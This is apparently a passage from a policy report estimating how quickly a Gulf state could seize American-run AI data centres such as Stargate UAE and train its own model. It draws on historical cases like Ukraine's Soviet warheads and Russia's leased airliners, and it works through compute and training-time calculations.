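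Commentators have also proposed data embassies for the American projects, but Just Security reported that it was unclear whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it. Data embassies would help most against compelled disclosure, because an Emirati or Saudi order to hand over model weights would then break the host's own law, and perhaps an agreement with Washington too. Unless the agreement also barred the host from entering the building and taking equipment, the government could still claim the chips without touching the data. A government willing to seize a cluster openly might also be willing to repeal the law first.

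### From possession to working control

A state that seizes the building must still gain control of several other layers before the cluster works for it. The table shows who would normally control each layer at an American-run site. At a Humain-run site, Humain's staff would hold most of the accounts and keys, but support would still come from the manufacturers.

| Layer | What it does | Who normally holds it |
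|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Keeps the machines running and stops them from overheating | Local utilities and the owner of the building |
| Administrator accounts | Determine who may run jobs and change settings | The operator, partly from abroad |
| Encryption keys | Make stored data readable, including model weights | The operator or its customer, on site or abroad |
| Firmware and management software | Start the machines, check their software and divide work among them | Chip and server makers; the operator |
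| Vendor support | Supplies updates and help with faults | Nvidia, AMD and the makers of servers and network equipment |
| Spare parts | Replace whatever fails | The operator's stock, refilled by manufacturers |
| Operating staff | Know how the cluster is built and how it fails | The operator, the facility company and contractors |

The host is strongest on power and cooling, because it controls the grid and, at Stargate UAE, a national company runs the facility. It could threaten to cut an American tenant's electricity, but doing so would also stop the compute it wanted. After a takeover, these systems would be a weakness for the host, which would need people who could keep all of them working. Brookings warns that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

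Administrator accounts govern the machines, while encryption keys protect the data. A government that wants only to train its own model could do without the old keys if it could put its own software on the machines. It would need the keys to read the previous user's files. War on the Rocks treats administrator privileges, model access and the location of data as levers that American companies and officials can audit or revoke. It also warns that careless key management could undo safeguards that look strict on paper.

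Firmware, the basic software built into a device, often accepts only updates signed by the manufacturer. This guards against tampering but leaves the host dependent on the manufacturer for later fixes. Management software, which assigns customers' work to servers, is a bigger obstacle at a cloud site such as Amazon's, because cloud companies write much of it themselves and run parts of it from elsewhere. A host that lost access to it would have to build a replacement before thousands of chips could work on one job. The host would have much less to replace at a cluster with standard Nvidia equipment and widely available software.

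Staff may matter more than any single technical lock, because many of the cluster's quirks, such as an unreliable network link or a rack that overheats, are known mainly to the people who run it. The host could offer them more money to stay. If they left, G42's facility staff could probably keep the building running, but they would not necessarily know how to run the AI systems. The loss of vendor support and spare parts would matter less in the first weeks than over several months, as chips and network parts fail.

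### Model weights stored on site

A host that could read a frontier model's weights would not need to train one, but whether a site holds such weights depends on what the cluster is used for. A company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi has the weights there, including unfinished versions. A company that only answers users' queries from Abu Dhabi also needs the weights there, because the chips cannot run the model without them. Brookings points out that answering queries benefits most from being near users, while training depends less on location. So a Gulf site that never trains anything could still hold a current commercial model. An American company could limit this risk by serving only smaller or older models from the region.

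Operators can encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to work on decrypted ones. Some recent chips can do this inside a secure enclave, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. The enclave receives the key only after it proves which software is running, a check called attestation. War on the Rocks recommends keeping frontier weights in such enclaves, logging every access and letting American auditors review the logs. This is a proposal for future deals, and the Gulf operators have not published enough detail to show how closely their sites would match it.

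An open seizure is a poor way to get weights because it alerts the operator, which can then withdraw keys it holds abroad and leave the host with unreadable files. A host that wanted the weights would have more reason to act quietly or use a secret legal order. The operator cannot withdraw the chips in the same way, and a host could hardly take hundreds of thousands of them without being noticed.

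Running a model from its weights also takes much less hardware. A host that could read the weights could run the model on its own chips, without using the American cluster. Splitting chips among several companies would not prevent this and could increase the risk, since each company that stored a frontier model on site would add another set of weights to protect.

A copied model would fall behind as its developer released new ones, though the host could train it further. Breakout time would shrink from months to perhaps days if the host had readable weights, but encrypted weights might never be of any use without the keys.

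### Location checks, remote disabling and permission to run

Governments and chip makers could also build controls into the chips. Location checks are the most advanced of the controls under discussion. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not say which chips the rule would cover.

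Core42 and Humain rent out computing capacity, so the requirement would probably apply to them. As worded, it does not cover American operators in the Gulf or a ministry that buys chips for its own use.

One way to check a chip's location is to time signals between it and trusted servers. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot show who is using the chip. That may be enough to catch smuggling to China, but it would reveal little about a seizure, because a seized cluster stays where it was. The checks would become useful if the host moved chips to another city to combine them, or if a whole cluster suddenly stopped reporting.

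If Nvidia's account is right, no one can remotely switch off a seized Nvidia chip. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, states that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too. Nvidia does accept optional software that the user controls. Under the 2026 requirement, affected companies can no longer decline the tool, but Nvidia presents the tool as a way to verify chips and does not describe any power to disable them. A cloud operator can still lock users out by revoking their accounts, but that would delay a host only until it could run the machines with its own software.

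A chip that runs only while it holds a valid digital licence would be a much greater obstacle. In this design, sometimes called offline licensing, the chip stops or slows down when the licence expires, until the issuer sends a new one. A host could then control the building, the staff and the accounts and still lose the compute within weeks. Offline licensing remains a proposal, and Nvidia's objection to built-in disabling controls suggests that the company would resist it. War on the Rocks suggests a weaker measure, in which contract terms automatically cut a partner's compute quota after a violation. These terms work only while the operator controls the quota, so a successful seizure would make them ineffective.

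### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks by law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed the package. The other two bills deal with advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China and other countries of concern, so they would do little to limit how a Gulf host uses clusters on its own territory.

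The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that drafts would let companies comply through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private that the company could track its chips.

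The measures most relevant to seizure would come later. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a Senate version of the bill that would give officials a year to assess further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification (checks on what a chip is computing). If they approved any, the requirements could follow within two years. On that schedule, a law passed in December 2026 might not produce workload checks until the end of 2029. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach its full gigawatt almost two years before then, so most of its chips could be in place before such a rule applied.

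The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could weaken the security of the systems that use the chips. The objection is stronger against remote shut-off than against inspections or inventory checks, which the drafts also allow.

### Whether nationalising and pooling would be difficult

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recognise that a Gulf state might pool its chips to build one massive model. They judge that "nationalizing and aggregating existing data centers would not be straightforward", and that dividing the chips among several companies would reduce the risk. They do not give reasons or estimate how long the process would take, and their judgement is more convincing for some steps than for others.

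Nationalising a cluster is legally easy, particularly in the UAE, where the national champion already owns the largest site. Gaining working control is harder, for the reasons above, and hardest where an American cloud company owns the servers and runs them with its own software.

Pooling chips would be difficult in both countries if they were spread over many sites. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange data constantly, and links between cities are slower than those inside one building. Companies also use different chips, networks and software, so Humain's AMD cluster in Saudi Arabia, for example, could not simply join an Nvidia cluster. Moving equipment to one site would take time, and location checks might detect it.

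A host may not need to combine clusters. The figures for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE imply about 3.6 H100-equivalents per chip. At that rate, the 150,000 chips Amazon plans for Riyadh would equal about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and the 35,000 that Humain won approval to buy in November 2025 would add about 126,000. If the Saudi government seized Amazon's cluster, adding Humain's would increase its compute by less than a quarter.

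Stargate UAE's first two buildings, at 253,000 H100-equivalents, fall short of the 400,000 mark that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set in 2025. The full gigawatt would hold about 2 million, twice the amount they thought could make the world's largest training cluster by 2027. Their argument for splitting chips among companies therefore weakens as single campuses grow, unless the tenants on each campus keep separate networks and control systems. Just Security expected that American officials or companies might push to divide the Abu Dhabi campus for similar reasons. The UAE reportedly plans to spread later capacity around the country, which may have part of the same effect.

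### How long taking control would take

No government is known to have seized a large AI cluster and used it, so the ranges below are estimates based on who controls the layers at each kind of site. They cover the time from the decision until the host can run its own large job, excluding time spent preparing data and code.

| Starting point | Estimated time to working control | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
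| A national company owns and runs the cluster | 0 to 4 weeks | Staff stay, and the host moves other customers off |
| The operator obeys a legal order | A few days to 4 weeks | Its systems abroad remain available |
| A national company owns the site, but an American company runs the AI systems | 1 to 6 months | The host keeps the facility staff and replaces the AI operators |
| An American company owns and runs the servers | 3 to 12 months | The host gets no help and must replace the management software |

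A commercial project gives a rough lower limit on how long a takeover would take. Nvidia says xAI began training on its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI had planned the installation and had Nvidia's full support. A host without the operator's engineers would save time because the machines were already installed, but it would have to work out how someone else had configured them. A month is therefore optimistic for a hostile takeover of an American-run cluster, and three to six months seems more likely.

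The upper figures are less certain. Damaged equipment, missing network parts or hard-to-remove firmware restrictions could leave some of the chips unusable indefinitely. The host could still go ahead with the rest, but the run would be slower. Preparation before the decision could shorten the wait considerably, especially if local engineers had spent years working beside the American operators. The host could also do some of the work while preparing the run, so that only the remainder would add to the total breakout time.

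## Earlier cases of states holding equipment that others controlled

The estimates above have no direct precedent to check them against. The nearest evidence comes from states that had other advanced equipment on their territory while outsiders kept the codes, parts or knowledge it depended on. Ukraine held Soviet nuclear warheads in the early 1990s, and Russia has held hundreds of Western-owned airliners since 2022. In 2025 the Dutch government took charge of a chipmaker but could not control the company's plants in China. The United States hosts a uranium enrichment plant whose centrifuge technology remains under European control.

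### Soviet nuclear warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles. About 2,600 shorter-range weapons were also there, but they went to Russia by mid-1992.

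Moscow controlled the launch of the missiles in Ukraine. Its orders reached the crews through underground cables, and only the Russian president had the briefcase and code that could unlock the system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" to stop a launch from Ukrainian territory. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, confirmed that engineers could not add one without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk settled for a spoken code that he shared with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine. The general was not supposed to carry out a launch order without the code, so Kravchuk's veto depended on the general's loyalty.

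That loyalty was uncertain in the first months. In February 1992 six bombers flew from a Ukrainian airbase to Russia and never came back. Ukraine had most of its strategic forces swear a new oath, though the top missile commanders did so only in early 1994. Budjeryn wrote in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that Moscow also kept control of the central warhead stores. Steven Pifer, a former American negotiator, recalls in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) that Ukrainian officials and retired Russian officers told him only Ukrainian personnel guarded the stores. Budjeryn accepted the correction. Ukraine therefore had full possession of the warheads but could not launch them.

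Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to make the nuclear weapons on its territory usable range from six months to 15 years. Time reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the weapons' electronic codes in six months to a year. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) cites two American studies from 1993 for an estimate of 6 to 18 months to gain launch control. The Kyiv Independent reports a 1990s estimate of five to seven years to restore the country's nuclear potential. The 15-year estimate comes from Vitaly Kataev, a former senior official of the Soviet arms industry, in a September 1994 memo, *About Strategic Nuclear Missiles and Other Weapons in Ukraine* (National Security Archive).

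| What Ukraine would have achieved | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the weapons' codes | 6 to 12 months | Russian officers, in Time |
| Control over launches | 6 to 18 months | American studies cited by Sinovets and Budjeryn |
| A restored nuclear potential | 5 to 7 years | Kyiv Independent |
| A home-built missile for the existing silos | At least 10 to 15 years | Kataev |

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as independent use. Ukraine might have been able to make some weapons work once within six months, but a force it could maintain and replace would have taken many years. Some estimates also came from people with a stake in the answer. Russian officers gained from alarming Washington, and Sinovets and Budjeryn find it hard to separate real Ukrainian tampering from Russian efforts to cause alarm. Kataev wanted Moscow to keep Ukraine dependent on it. On the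 other side, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) describes archival research in which a future CIA director under President Clinton concluded that Ukraine did have the means to operate an arsenal.

Launch control would not have made every weapon useful. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, thought the 46 SS-24 missiles would be the easiest to convert, because a Ukrainian factory had built them. But their minimum range was 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit targets in European Russia. The 130 older SS-19s could have hit Moscow, but they ran on toxic, corrosive fuel and were due to wear out in 1998.

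The bombers' cruise missiles had the weakest protection. Blair dismissed their code locks as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". But in May 1993 a Russian official told the American embassy in Moscow that Russia had also removed the flight codes from all the air-launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases, according to the National Security Archive's *Ukraine Chronology*. Breaking the locks on the warheads would not have replaced those codes.

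Moscow also benefited from delay, because the warheads were ageing and Ukraine had no plant to service them. Kataev put a warhead's permitted life at 12 years, because its tritium decays and its ageing plutonium becomes more dangerous to handle. The warheads in Ukraine were already at least five to eight years old. In 1993 Ukraine's space agency estimated that a guidance system for the SS-24s, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. Kataev advised Moscow to stop asking for the warheads after a while, since Ukraine would eventually ask Russia to take them and have to pay for the transfer.

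Ukraine had some technical leverage, because its Pivdenmash factory serviced missiles deployed in Russia. But its government used the arsenal mainly to bargain. It claimed to own the weapons to obtain compensation and security guarantees, while still promising to give them up. General Anatoliy Lopata, who headed the general staff, told Sinovets that no one had ever asked the staff to plan for operational control. Nobody therefore tested the estimates of 6 to 18 months.

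Washington and Moscow put pressure on Ukraine, refusing to accept a new nuclear state, and Ukrainian diplomats expected isolation and sanctions if their country tried to become one. Then, under a three-way agreement of January 1994, Russia gave Ukraine fuel for its power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States paid to dismantle missiles and bombers. Ukraine joined the NPT that December and received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

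### Western-leased airliners in Russia

Russia already knew how to use the aircraft it kept in 2022 because its airlines were flying them. At the start of the full-scale war, Russian airlines were leasing at least 400 airliners from Western owners, most of them Boeings and Airbuses, according to Quadrant Chambers' *Russian aircraft insurance LP claims judgment handed down* (2025). The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions almost immediately. In March 2022, Russia banned the export or return of foreign-owned aircraft, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

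Most of the jets had been registered in Bermuda, and the Russian government moved them to its own register. Leasing companies could recover only aircraft that were abroad. The trade publication ch-aviation lists two Boeings that AerCap, an Irish leasing company, repossessed in Türkiye in early March, and an Airbus it recovered in Taiwan.

Sanctions cut Russian airlines off from new parts, technical updates and the manufacturers' engineers. The airlines kept flying by stripping parts from grounded aircraft, buying others through third countries and doing more repairs in Russia. Newer models were harder to maintain. S7, one of Russia's largest airlines, grounded many of its latest Airbus jets because it could not get their American engines overhauled. Russian authorities now certify the aircraft themselves, so outsiders cannot easily judge the fleet's condition as of 2026.

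The owners claimed on their insurance, and the High Court decided the largest London case in June 2025, more than three years after the invasion. The case covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for $4.7 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). The court awarded AerCap about $1 billion.

Russia later bought some of the aircraft it had kept. AviTrader (2025) reports settlements of more than $2.5 billion for over 100 jets, or roughly $25 million each, which transferred ownership to Russian airlines. In one settlement, the Russian state-owned insurer NSK paid AerCap $645 million for 17 jets and five spare engines, and AerCap gave up its claims against the Russian side.

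A host that seized a cluster might reach a similar settlement. By the time it paid, the equipment might be too old for the original owner to want back.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The Dutch government had legal authority over Nexperia but could not get all of the company to work. Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics, and belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, as Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) explains.

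On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law, over Nexperia. The government feared that the company's expertise and production capacity would move to China, according to the law firm CMS. The order let the minister block or reverse the company's decisions while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It did not nationalise Nexperia. In separate proceedings, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee.

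These steps gave the Dutch side control of the head office within weeks, but Nexperia relied on Chinese affiliates and subcontractors to assemble and test its chips. China banned these companies from exporting to the Netherlands. Bits&Chips' *Dutch government seizes control over Nexperia amid national security concerns* reports that the ban hit Nexperia's plant in Guangdong province. Carmakers around the world soon ran short of chips, and their losses gave governments outside the dispute a reason to want it settled quickly.

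The minister later withdrew the order, but the company remained split. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that the Chinese subsidiary began producing its own 12-inch wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. That made it less dependent on the rest of the company for supplies. Wingtech sought compensation under an investment treaty between the Netherlands and China. In January 2026, the allegations of mismanagement were still before the Dutch court.

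A finished cluster is less exposed to this kind of embargo because it does not need a steady supply of partly finished goods from abroad. The closest parallel is a cloud site whose management software runs partly in another country, because the operator could withdraw an essential service, much as China cut off assembly and testing shortly after the Dutch order. An embargo could also stop the chip deliveries that the host's later plans depend on.

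### Enrichment plants with closed centrifuges

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment group, runs a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, using centrifuges whose design the United States does not control. The plant opened in 2010, and Urenco gives its capacity as 4.3 million separative work units (SWU) a year. At the earlier figure of 5,000 SWU per bomb, it could produce enough material for about 860 bombs a year. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the arrangement is not meant to prevent an American breakout.

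The main purpose of the secrecy is to stop the technology from spreading. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs from Urenco's programme and used them to help Pakistan build a bomb. Secrecy also protects Urenco's business. A separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, owns and controls all the classified knowledge of how to design and make Urenco's centrifuges, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of the firm at the time.

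Engineers call this a "black box" arrangement because the host gets the output of the machines without learning how to make them. At Eunice, Enrichment Technology's American branch runs the centrifuge assembly building. Treaties support the company's secrecy. A 1990 agreement protected information sent to the United States for the project, and a 1992 agreement set the terms for transferring the technology and building a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The governments still monitor the arrangement. In 2025 the American nuclear regulator cited the 1992 treaty when it invited German officials to see work on restarting the assembly building (NRC, *Invitation to Visit the Urenco, USA Enrichment Facility*).

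A government that seized a plant with closed centrifuges might be able to reconnect them to enrich uranium to higher levels, but it could not easily copy them or replace those that failed. No host is known to have tried, so there is no record of how long the reconnection would take.

Legal limits on the technology also depend on their wording. In 2026 Britain asked Urenco to support a military enrichment programme, though the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) suggests that a separate plant would be more practical. Urenco's founding treaty bars the partners from using the technology commercially outside the group but does not explicitly bar non-commercial uses such as making military uranium. Britain also helped develop the technology, so it would start with knowledge that an ordinary host lacks.

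### How a hosted cluster compares

These four cases were chosen because they resemble a hosted cluster, so they don't show how likely a host is to seize one or succeed in using it. Estimating that would require also counting the many foreign-controlled plants, aircraft and weapons that host states have left alone.

| Case | What the state held | What outsiders withheld | Time to independent use | Outcome |
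|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1991–1996 | Nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | Launch codes and warhead servicing | 6 to 18 months for launch control, by estimate; not attempted | Gave up the warheads for fuel, aid and assurances |
| Russia, from 2022 | At least 400 leased airliners | New parts and makers' support | None needed | Kept most aircraft and later paid for some |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Legal control of Nexperia | Assembly and testing in China | Not achieved under the order | Withdrew the order; court case continued |
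| United States, from 2010 | An enrichment plant on its soil | Centrifuge designs and manufacture | Not attempted | Arrangement still in force |

An American-run cluster is like Ukraine's nuclear arsenal in that a state can possess it without controlling it. Local guards could hold the building while people abroad controlled the accounts, and the outcome might depend on which side the staff took. But a warhead has one use and needs the right codes, whereas a chip can run new software once the host gets past the old controls. Encrypted model weights are more like warheads than chips are, because they are useless without their keys.

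The 6 to 18 months estimated for Ukraine overlaps with the 3 to 12 months estimated above for a cluster whose servers belong to an American company. This does not confirm the cluster estimate, because engineers working on a cluster would face different obstacles from Ukraine's, and Ukraine never tried to overcome its own.

A cluster run by G42 or Humain is more like the Russian airliners. Trained local staff would already be operating it, so the host could keep it running while supplies ran down. Russia's experience suggests that withdrawing support is a weak way to stop a project lasting only months. However, the comparison may overstate the host's ability to keep the cluster running, because airlines can buy used parts in a large worldwide market, while replacements for the newest AI servers would probably be harder to find.

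The chip itself resembles the closed centrifuge, because neither Gulf state can manufacture Nvidia's processors, however many it owns. A seizure followed by an embargo would therefore leave the host with a fixed number of ageing chips while developers elsewhere kept buying newer ones.

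## How long a national training run would take

Once a host can run its own jobs on a cluster, the time needed to train a new model depends mainly on how much computing the model requires and how fast the machines can do it. On the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, a run the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 4 would take about 11 weeks. The other work needed to produce the model could take much longer, and a newcomer's model would probably still be well short of the frontier.

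### The training-time formula

The length of the run follows from the division introduced earlier:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Doubling either the number of weights in the model or the amount of text it is trained on roughly doubles the operations a training run needs.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second when nothing slows it down. It is higher with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, because 8-bit numbers are less precise but faster to process. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100.

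They assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation during the main part of training. The H800 exchanges data more slowly than the H100, which lowers that range somewhat. They assume at most 20 percent for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the chips spend much of that stage generating answers. The examples below use 30 percent, assuming a Gulf host would have better hardware than the H800 but little practice with clusters this large.

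Published estimates differ on how many chips a given power supply can run. Just Security's ratio of 35,000 Blackwell chips to 100 MW is 2.9 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the rate that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give for the GB200, then 200 MW would run 175,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is about 45 percent higher, at 253,000. At 2.5 H100s per chip, that would be about 101,000 chips using 2 kilowatts each.

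The examples use Epoch AI's figure because it describes an actual Gulf site. The gap also affects the estimate for Riyadh, where Amazon's planned 150,000 chips would equal 375,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 per chip, but 540,000 at the 3.6 per chip obtained by dividing Epoch AI's compute by Just Security's chip count.

### How many operations a frontier model needs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ calculations, which the New York Times published in October 2026.

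Anthropic seems to need much less. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and in many cases far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier. The figure also covers reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

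A training run's size is a poor guide to the model's quality. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that it was trained without better methods that other companies had found. Those companies keep their best methods secret, so a host that knew only the published ones might need several times Anthropic's compute to get the same result.

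### Training times at 100 MW, 200 MW and 1 GW

For 200 MW, the calculation is:

253,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6.5 × 10²⁴ ≈ 77 days

The table repeats the calculation for three cluster sizes and three run sizes. The 100 MW row uses half the 200 MW estimate, and the 1 GW row uses Epoch AI's projection for the complete Stargate UAE.

| Power | H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ operations (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra, approximately) |
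|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 126,500 | 31 days | 154 days | 308 days |
| 200 MW | 253,000 | 15 days | 77 days | 154 days |
| 1 GW | 2.02 million | 2 days | 10 days | 19 days |

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar calculation for the largest site in December 2025, which could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could complete about ten a month.

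The longest time in the table is probably impractical. Epoch AI estimates that a run of more than about nine months makes little sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods could finish with a better model. A host without access to new chips would gain less from waiting, but it could still benefit from better methods.

Other developers would also keep improving while the host trained. They track progress partly through pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning, with lower loss being better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss, measured on the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after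 that. If the newer rate continued through a 154-day run, OpenAI's loss would fall as much during the run as it used to fall in three years.

The 1 GW row looks alarming mainly because it compares a cluster planned for 2028 with training runs from 2025 and 2026. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year from 10²⁷ operations in late 2026, they would need about 5.7 × 10²⁷ by January 2028, when Epoch AI expects the campus to reach a full gigawatt. A run of that size would take the complete campus about 110 days, which is between the 77 days the first phase would need for Grok 4 and the 154 days it would need for GPT-6 Astra. The campus's growth would therefore roughly offset the growth in frontier runs, unless developers agreed to stop increasing the size of those runs or other companies learned to train with as little compute as Anthropic.

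### How the answer changes with each input

Training time is proportional to the number of operations and inversely proportional to the other three inputs. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from a baseline in which a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 200 MW takes 77 days.

| Changed assumption | Training time |
|---|---|
| Utilisation of 40 percent | 58 days |
| Utilisation of 15 percent | 154 days |
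| 175,000 H100-equivalents, from Just Security's ratio | 111 days |
| 8-bit numbers, at the speed Denain and Wu assume | 50 days |
| One fifth of the operations in reinforcement learning, at 10 percent utilisation | 108 days |
| Only a tenth of the chips available | 771 days |

Utilisation is the input that depends most on the host's skill. An experienced team might finish in under two months a run that would take a struggling team five months on the same machines. The split between main training and reinforcement learning matters almost as much. In the table's example, reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the operations but more than 40 percent of the time.

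The last row shows that quiet diversion would work badly on a small cluster. A host that could hide its use of only a tenth of the first 200 MW would need more than two years for the run. With a tenth of the full gigawatt, it would need about 97 days, so quiet diversion becomes practical as the campus grows.

### Experiments, failures, data and conversion

Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

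Spending on compute roughly follows chip-hours, so these shares can also be applied to cluster time. If a host's final run took up the same share of its cluster time as MiniMax's, a 77-day run would be part of an 11-month programme. At OpenAI's share, the programme would last more than two years. Using the full gigawatt would shorten the two programmes to about six weeks and 14 weeks, though researchers might then be unable to plan and interpret experiments fast enough to keep the chips busy.

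A newcomer should need fewer experiments than OpenAI, because some of OpenAI's spending goes to research for later models and a follower can copy what already works. Denain and Wu find only weak support for this. MiniMax fits the pattern, but Z.ai, which also follows the leaders, devotes nearly as large a share of its compute to other work as OpenAI does. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that such experiments are essential before a company commits to an expensive run.

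A host could run many of these experiments before breaking out, because they need far fewer chips than the final run. Epoch AI lists G42 alongside Anthropic as a user of Lake Mariner, an American data centre that had about 110,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. G42 could test training methods at sites like this while relations with Washington remained good, and its engineers would keep what they learned even if they lost access.

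Hardware faults slow the final run too. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 101,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Engineers limit the damage by regularly saving the unfinished model and restarting from the latest copy. This requires well-tested software, and slow restarts reduce utilisation. A run can also fail because training becomes unstable or the model turns out badly, and repeating it would double the training time.

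The internet has plenty of text for training, but cleaning it well takes skill. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers had selected and cleaned their data carefully. Reinforcement learning also needs large sets of tasks that software can score, and these are slow to build.

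A cluster that serves users may need changes before it can train a large model. To answer queries, an operator can divide the chips into many small groups, each running its own copy of a model and exchanging little data with the others. Training on all the chips at once needs fast links between the groups. If the operator did not install them, the host would have to accept lower utilisation or buy network equipment that is hard to get under an embargo. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's theoretical performance does not always match its usefulness for large training runs.

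How long a national training run would take depends partly on whether OpenAI builds Stargate UAE's first phase for training or for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so its Abu Dhabi site could do either. A host could use a training site with few changes, but might need weeks or months to rebuild one designed to serve users.

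### Researchers and the Emirati models

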